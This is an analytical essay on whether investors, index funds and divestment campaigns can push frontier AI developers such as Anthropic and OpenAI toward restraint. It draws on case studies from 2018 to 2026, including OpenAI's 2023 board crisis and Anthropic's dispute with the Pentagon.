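Companies found it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot in 2026. They had usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to agree before leaving a proposal out. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop responding to most of these requests until October 2026.

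Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, someone who bought Anthropic stock at the listing must hold $25,000 of it for a year, or $2,000 of it for three years, before submitting a shareholder proposal. They could then make their case in public and force Anthropic to reply, even though the founders could defeat the proposal with one share.

### The argument over founder control

Founders defend special shares as protection from investors who want quick profits. Suppose Anthropic finished a model that might help people build biological weapons, and delaying it for six months would cost $10 billion in sales. If Anthropic had only ordinary shares, a hedge fund could buy a stake, persuade other investors that the caution was excessive, and replace directors until the company released the model. The founders' share and the trust prevent this, and also prevent a competitor from buying the company against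 the founders' wishes.

Without the Class F share, the founders' stakes would have given them only a limited say after the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Such arrangements have not clearly hurt investors at other companies. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control, so the share structure may not have caused the higher returns.

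Critics reply that the same structure protects the founders when they are wrong. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that founder control becomes harder to justify with time, because a brilliant founder's skills may go out of date while their financial stake shrinks. Anthropic's founders own about 13 percent of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3 percent between them but still 50.1 percent of the general vote. The smaller stake would weaken their financial reason to run the company well, but also their financial reason to take dangerous risks for profit, so it may be an advantage for safety.

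Anthropic's trust is supposed to provide the accountability that shareholders can't. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also could not find a clear statement in the prospectus of who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer on this point, although many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board.

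Founder control protects cautious decisions only if the founders want to make them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, which the company says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. He thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The filing also indicates that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The founders' independence would therefore be little comfort to someone who thinks the pursuit of superintelligence is itself the danger.

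An investor whose shares carry little or no control would not necessarily do better with one vote per share. Microsoft's and Amazon's shareholders already have one vote per share and rejected even requests for reports, and people who paid $83 for Anthropic stock were mostly hoping for growth. Equal votes would give campaigners a real chance of winning modest demands, such as outside testing, but would also let profit-seeking investors abandon whatever restraint the founders now practice. On present evidence, the second effect would probably be larger.

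### Index funds and newly listed companies

An index fund holds shares in the companies on a published list, usually investing more in the more valuable ones. When a company joins the list, the fund sells a little of its other holdings to buy shares in it. The fund's manager does not decide whether the company is a good investment or good for the world.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large nonfinancial companies on the exchange, on 21 December 2026. New companies now wait only 15 trading days instead of months, under a rule that also admitted SpaceX quickly, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that MSCI brought Anthropic's entry forward to 30 November, while the S&P 500 still requires 12 months of trading.

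Investment products with more than $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100. Estimates of how much Anthropic stock they must buy range from about $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), to more than $12 billion, which Parekh attributes to JPMorgan. The figure for SpaceX was about $8.5 billion.

A pension fund can stop some of this buying by giving its manager a list of companies to exclude, or by choosing an index that omits them. The manager then puts the money into the remaining companies. If investors with a tenth of the $800 billion excluded Anthropic, demand for its shares would fall by between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion. Even the larger drop is less than 0.08 percent of Anthropic's market value of $1.58 trillion on 3 December and, by van der Beck's estimate of 40 cents per dollar, would lower the share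 price by about 0.03 percent.

Other sellers will matter far more that month. On 15 December, employees and early investors become free to sell up to 303 million shares, worth about $37 billion at the 3 December price of $121.04. That is at least three times what the index funds are likely to need to buy.

Expected demand from index funds may have helped Anthropic when it listed. Investors will pay more for new shares at a listing if they know that index funds must buy some from them a month later. Parekh argues that Anthropic was counting on these buyers all along. An exclusion list would therefore have more effect if large funds adopted it before a developer listed. The most obvious remaining opportunity is OpenAI, which expects to list in 2027.

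### What an exclusion costs the investor

A fund that owns the whole market can exclude Anthropic alone at fairly little cost. Excluding every company that builds or finances frontier AI mostly means giving up other businesses, as when a fund sells Microsoft to avoid OpenAI. In 2024, Alphabet earned about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising, and Amazon earned about 17 percent of its revenue from cloud computing, which includes its AI services.

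A fund that drops all these companies also risks earning less than its index. Suppose the excluded companies make up 10 percent of a pension fund's index and return 30 percentage points more than the other companies in one year. The fund then earns 3 percentage points less than the index, or $300 million on a $10 billion portfolio. If the excluded companies instead return 30 points less than the others, the fund beats the index by the same amount, but trustees are more likely to face complaints for trailing the index than praise for beating it.

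Many funds use a revenue threshold to decide whether to exclude a diversified company. Norway's oil fund can exclude a company that gets at least 30 percent of its revenue from coal used for power, though its ethics council also judges companies' conduct. A 30 percent threshold for frontier AI would cover Anthropic, and OpenAI once it lists, but not Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. It might also cover SpaceX if renting computers to a developer counts as frontier AI revenue, because Anthropic's payments are large compared with SpaceX's other revenue.

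### Exclusions so far

No large institution appears to have excluded a company for developing advanced AI. The exclusions people sometimes cite as precedents concern surveillance, weapons or the treatment of people in occupied territory.

The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir, an American data analysis company, in October 2024. It worried that Palantir's work for Israel might contribute to violations of international law in the occupied Palestinian territories. Storebrand had already excluded IBM that year for supplying a biometric database to the Israeli authorities. In December 2022, Norway's oil fund excluded Cognyte, an Israeli company whose surveillance tools had reached governments accused of serious human rights abuses.

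Palantir's products use AI, but Storebrand objected to what a particular customer might do with them. Palantir could address that objection by dropping the customer or limiting the contract, just as Microsoft withdrew some services from one military unit and kept the rest of its business. An investor who objects to superintelligence, however, wants the developer to abandon its main goal, whoever its customers are.

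Storebrand's decision to sell its IBM shares is still a useful precedent for divesting from a large, diversified technology company because of a small part of its business. An institution could do the same with Alphabet or Amazon if it had a clear rule that their AI work broke. Storebrand could appeal to international law, which already covers occupied territory. No comparable law covers building superintelligence, so the first institution to exclude a company for it would have to write the rule itself and defend it to the people whose money it manages.

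## Whether these investors respond to reputational pressure

A developer loses almost nothing when investors sell its shares, and shareholders can't outvote most of the founders, so a divestment campaign would have to work mainly by damaging reputations. Five events between 2018 and 2026 offer some indirect evidence of how investors and developers react to that pressure, though none was a divestment campaign against AI.

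### The argument from stigma

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury's *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013) first estimated how much money a campaign against oil, gas and coal companies could move. University endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion and had 2 to 5 percent of it in oil and gas shares. If they all divested completely, they would sell at most $600 billion of shares, and investors with no objection would probably buy them quickly. Earlier campaigns had persuaded only a small minority to sell. Of more than 1,000 institutions that might have sold tobacco shares, only about 80 had substantially done so over three decades.

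Ansar and colleagues expected much larger effects from stigma, which can cost a company customers, suppliers, staff and political support. They thought new laws were among the most important of these effects. In almost every campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco, apartheid South Africa and the war in Darfur, campaigners successfully lobbied for laws that restricted the companies.

The prospect of a law can lower a share price before legislators vote, because it worries even investors who have no moral objection. The company described earlier pays $10 a share every year and trades at $125. If a campaign convinces investors that there is a one in five chance of a law that would halve those payments, the average payment they expect falls to $9 and the price falls to $112.50, a drop of 10 percent. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, a boycott of AI developers would raise the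 return investors require by 1.7 basis points, which would lower the same price by about 0.2 percent.

The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than it looks, because campaigners and legislators may both be reacting to the same scandal, and sometimes the government acts first. Ansar and colleagues report that American pension funds began selling tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1994 to push for tighter regulation. They also predicted that a few fossil fuel companies would become scapegoats while others avoided most of the blame, and they did not expect stigma to close down an industry.

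AI developers may be more exposed to stigma than oil companies in one respect. They depend on a fairly small number of researchers whom competitors are eager to hire, so they would suffer quickly if a bad reputation drove those researchers away.

### OpenAI's staff and investors in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The investors had no votes that could reverse the decision. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global still began working to bring him back, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023).

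Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*. Many employees therefore stood to lose a large payout if Altman did not return.

On Sunday Microsoft said it would hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and some of their colleagues for a new AI unit, and it soon offered jobs to the rest of the staff. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

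BNN Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent anything similar from happening again. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that some venture capital firms considered suing because their investments might become worthless if Altman and the staff left.

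Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave, according to California Insider. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged at the same trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others.

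The board's defeat has other explanations. Many employees were loyal to Altman, most had money at stake, and the board gave them little reason to support its decision. Toner also had a motive to blame outside forces for the board's failure. But she was a target of the threats, so her account is good evidence that Microsoft's offer mattered.

In this case, investors applied the pressure and the nonprofit's directors gave way. The investors acted to protect their money, not because anyone shamed them. They succeeded without formal control because nearly all the staff wanted the same outcome. A campaign for restraint would also need the staff's support, but it would probably have to ask them to accept a loss, whereas Altman's return protected their shares.

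### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025, some Microsoft employees who had protested for more than a year were pressing the company to end all its work for the Israeli military. That May, Microsoft said an internal review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August, *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed several of the employees involved. On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

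The investors played a small part. The shareholder proposal on customers' misuse of technology came to a vote only in December, after Microsoft had acted. No large shareholder is known to have threatened to sell.

The newspaper report seems to have mattered most. Employees and shareholders had complained for months without this result, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after journalists published specific facts about one customer. Smith cited Microsoft's existing rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft could therefore enforce its own terms without admitting that the protesters were right about the rest of its Israeli business, which it kept.

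The effect on the surveillance itself is uncertain, because another supplier could apparently take Microsoft's place. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### Saudi Arabia after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi

Investors faced reputational pressure in October 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was about to hold an investment conference in Riyadh, and journalists asked prominent guests whether they still planned to go.

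Many withdrew from the conference, including the heads of JPMorgan, BlackRock, Blackstone and Uber. Altman suspended his role as an adviser to Neom, the crown prince's planned desert city. A few went further, including Richard Branson, who suspended talks about a $1 billion Saudi investment in his space companies, and the talent agency Endeavor, which later returned $400 million it had received from the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

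Masayoshi Son canceled a speech at the conference but met the crown prince privately. The Saudi fund had promised $45 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, nearly half the total. In November 2018 Son condemned the murder but said that SoftBank had a responsibility to the Saudi people to manage their money and would keep working with the kingdom.

Most of the others soon returned. In April 2019, six months after the murder, the Saudi state oil company Aramco sold $12 billion of bonds with JPMorgan's help, and investors offered to buy roughly $100 billion. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, spoke at a conference in Riyadh the same month. By October 2019, many of the financiers who had stayed away from the crown prince's conference were attending it again.

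The kingdom probably lost some investment and a good deal of prestige because of the boycott, but the crown prince kept his position. The executives gave up very little by missing one conference, far less than they would have by refusing Saudi business for years. Press attention had faded by the time Aramco's bonds went on sale. Few of the boycotters had set conditions for returning, so they could go back whenever they chose.

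An institution that excludes AI developers could avoid this problem by publishing the conditions for ending the exclusion. It would still have to maintain it after the initial attention faded, while its competitors made money.

### xAI's funding round during the Grok outcry

In late December 2025, some users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs other people had posted into sexualized images without their consent, according to Gizmodo. Victims and politicians protested. *xAI raises $20 billion in Series E funding* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that authorities in Europe and India had started investigations by the time xAI announced its next funding round.

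xAI announced the funding round on 6 January 2026. It had hoped for $15 billion and raised $20 billion from investors including the fund managers Fidelity and Baron Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX, according to *xAI Raises $20 Billion Series E* (Chowdhry, 2026). Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco joined as strategic investors. The round valued xAI at $230 billion, Sacra reports, and SpaceX bought the company less than four weeks later in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Musk controlled both sides of that deal, so the higher price is weak evidence of what outside investors thought.

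*Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) contrasts the investment with the harm to women whose pictures Grok had altered. No investor is known to have withdrawn because of that harm. But large funding rounds take months to arrange, and most of these investors had probably committed before the first images spread. The round shows that a week or two of outrage did not stop investors who were about to pay, but not whether they would have started negotiations during such an outcry.

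xAI and X did change Grok, though only after governments had become involved. On 9 January X limited most of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In the middle of the month, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk had dismissed much of the criticism as an excuse for censorship, so the threat of losing access to whole countries probably had more effect than embarrassment.

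### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government pressured Anthropic directly, and its investors had to decide whether to defend it. Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

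On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's investors Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply the military.

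The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The wider ban Hegseth described could have done far more damage, because businesses supplied about 80 percent of that revenue and many of them also work for the government.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, avoided taking sides and declined to support Anthropic when the dispute came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Other investors also said nothing in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believed.

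Investors did more in private. Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq talked to Anthropic's executives and to other investors, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Some investors also contacted people they knew in the administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban on Claude at all military contractors. A technology trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia expressed concern about the label in a letter that did not name Anthropic.

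The investors disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Some told Reuters that Amodei had needlessly antagonized officials. Others thought he could no longer give in without alienating employees and the customers his stance had attracted. Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found similar divisions. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap said he disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital said Amodei had done the right thing even if it hurt the company. Six people are a tiny sample of about 270 investors, and none of them seems to have been among the largest.

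Microsoft gave Anthropic the most public help. After the department made the label official in early March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense, according to Fortune (2026). Google and Amazon also said their cloud customers could keep using Claude for non-defense work.

Microsoft then supported Anthropic in court. On 10 March, a day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief asking the judge to suspend the label temporarily. Its main reason was that a pause would let Anthropic and the department negotiate a settlement. It also argued at length that the label would be costly for contractors. The department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had made the label effective immediately, so contractors would have to find and rebuild every affected product at once. Microsoft added that AI should not carry out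 domestic mass surveillance or be able to start a war on its own, which was close to Anthropic's position. Microsoft sold products containing Claude to the military, so it had a strong business reason to file the brief whatever it thought about the ethics.

The courts reached different conclusions because the government had used two separate laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of the labels was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

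In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that about 90 percent of the classified AI workload had already moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

Anthropic kept its two exceptions and still raised money during the dispute. Amazon invested again in April, and other investors supplied $65 billion in May. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks before the label became official, so investors could see that growth was adding far more revenue than the lost contract would take away. They might have pressed Amodei harder if the government had cut off a third of Anthropic's sales.

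### ChatGPT users and OpenAI's military contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after Hegseth's threat, and many users were angry. US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on 28 February from the day before, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app rose 775 percent. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

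These percentages look large partly because few people delete an app or write a bad review on an ordinary day. They don't show how many users OpenAI lost or how many came back.

OpenAI nevertheless changed the agreement within three days. Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). New wording barred the department from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

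The concession was limited. OpenAI kept the contract, which still allowed all lawful uses, and had said from the start that the original terms ruled out mass surveillance. The new ban covers "deliberate" tracking, which leaves some room for incidental surveillance. OpenAI's employees may also have influenced the change, since some had publicly supported Anthropic's limits.

OpenAI's investors do not seem to have minded the backlash. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had promised their $110 billion by the end of February, before most of the backlash. The smaller investors, including the University of California's investment office, had a month to consider it before the round closed on 31 March, and still invested about $12 billion. They may have expected most users to stay, as most did.

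### Who applied the pressure and what they asked for

The table treats the government's pressure on Anthropic and the customers' pressure on OpenAI as separate cases, because they pushed in opposite directions.

| Case | Who applied pressure | What they wanted | What investors did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2018 | Journalists and the public | Distance from the crown prince | Many stayed away from a conference | Most were back within a year |
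| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff and investors | Altman's return and a new board | Offered jobs, held back money | Altman returned in five days |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff, journalists and some shareholders | An end to work for the Israeli military | Filed a proposal | Microsoft cut some services to one unit |
| xAI, January 2026 | The public and regulators | An end to sexualized images of real people | Completed the funding round | X restricted Grok's image tools |
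| Anthropic, 2026 | The US government | Removal of two limits on military use | Mostly sought a quiet settlement | Anthropic kept the limits and lost the work |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Customers | An end to the military contract, or tighter limits | Kept investing | OpenAI added surveillance limits in three days |

The developers and Microsoft responded fastest to people who could take away something they needed. OpenAI could not have operated in 2023 without its staff, and X did not want to lose access to whole countries. The investors in these cases mostly followed their financial interests. They acted quickly in 2023, when they could have lost their entire investment, and did little about Grok or OpenAI's military contract, which barely threatened their returns.

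The investors were also more careful not to offend the government than the public. Jassy's silence is understandable, since Amazon sells to the military and the government could harm it far more than a petition could. This supports Ansar and colleagues' emphasis on legislation, because a government that turned against the pursuit of superintelligence would get investors' attention immediately. But the US government also wants advanced AI for its own military, and in this dispute it punished a developer for imposing limits. An investor worried about official disapproval could reasonably conclude that caution was the riskier position.

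The size of the demand seems to matter too. Protesters asked Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military, but it withdrew only some services from one unit. Some of OpenAI's critics wanted it to drop the military contract, but it added two paragraphs instead. Both companies made the smallest change that answered the most specific complaint. If this pattern holds, a campaign that asked a developer to abandon superintelligence might get an outside safety test or a new oversight committee. That would be worth having, but campaigners would need to decide beforehand whether to count it as a success.

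Even a narrow demand can fail. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove only two exceptions, and Anthropic refused because those exceptions were part of the reason people worked there and bought its products. Six cases also can't establish a general rule, especially since these became famous partly because something dramatic happened. Companies may have ignored hundreds of quieter campaigns, or given in to some before the public heard of them.

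### The lack of a direct test

Supporters of divestment can fairly reply that no large institution seems to have tried it on AI developers. The way the developers and their investors reacted to the outcry over Grok's images may tell us little about how they would react if 50 universities called their main goal immoral.

Earlier campaigns also looked weak at first. Ansar and colleagues describe how they usually spread from churches and health organizations to universities and cities, and only then to large pension funds and the wider market. In 1980 American churches pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa, but the campaign had hardly any visible effect by 1982. In 1986 and 1987 Harvard and Columbia sold shares in companies operating there, and Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act in 1986.

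This is a good reason not to declare the approach a failure, but it isn't evidence that the approach would work. It also raises a timing problem. If a campaign that began in 2027 took as long to reach Congress as the one over South Africa, it would succeed in 2033. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, after which it will depend much less on any one group of investors. Son has predicted superintelligence by about 2034, and many people in the industry expect it much sooner.

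A real test would need a specific demand, a deadline and investors whom the developer wants. For example, ten large pension funds could announce that they will not buy shares at OpenAI's listing unless it gives an outside organization four weeks to test each major model. If OpenAI agreed and a developer that had not faced the demand did nothing similar, the funds could reasonably claim some credit. If OpenAI refused and still sold all the shares it offered at the price it wanted, that would be evidence that developers can ignore such investors. A refusal might still help the campaign if the announcement led legislators to take up the same demand.

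### Have developers freed themselves from their investors?

Campaigns aimed at investors assume that investors can influence developers. A 2024 LessWrong post, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, questions that assumption. It suggests that investors may not be forcing developers to put profit before safety, although people often explain the race to build more capable AI that way. Over many years, companies that ignore profit tend to fail or go unfunded, but investors often can't prevent a particular bad decision, as FTX's investors discovered. If developers have escaped their investors' control, it may hardly matter whether the investors understand the dangers of the technology.

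The author expected the answer to vary with the company, the decision and the length of time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since treated their investors differently. One commenter on the post recalled that OpenAI once told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Another doubted that this warning would count for much in court unless the company's legal structure supported it. In 2025 OpenAI gave its investors ordinary shares, after some of them had made their funding conditional on a restructuring. Anthropic's founders kept control when the company listed, so its investors have fewer formal rights than most shareholders.

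Some comments recommended studying informal power instead. One pointed out that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI in November 2023 but could threaten to hire its staff and rebuild its products. OpenAI also had to think about future investors, who would look at how it had treated existing investors. The commenter suspected that talented people, and their fascination with what they were building, might matter even more than money.

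The Pentagon dispute fits that view. Anthropic's investors included some of the richest companies in the world, and many of them wanted a settlement. They did not get one, at least partly because employees and customers supported Amodei's refusal. In 2023, OpenAI's investors got nearly everything they asked for, with 97 percent of the staff on their side.

A campaign that persuaded Thrive or Amazon to ask for restraint might achieve little if the developer's researchers wanted to keep going. If a few hundred researchers threatened to leave over safety, they could put serious pressure on the company without investors' help. They would have less leverage than OpenAI's staff did in 2023 unless another employer offered to take them all, and the companies most able to make that offer are building the same technology.
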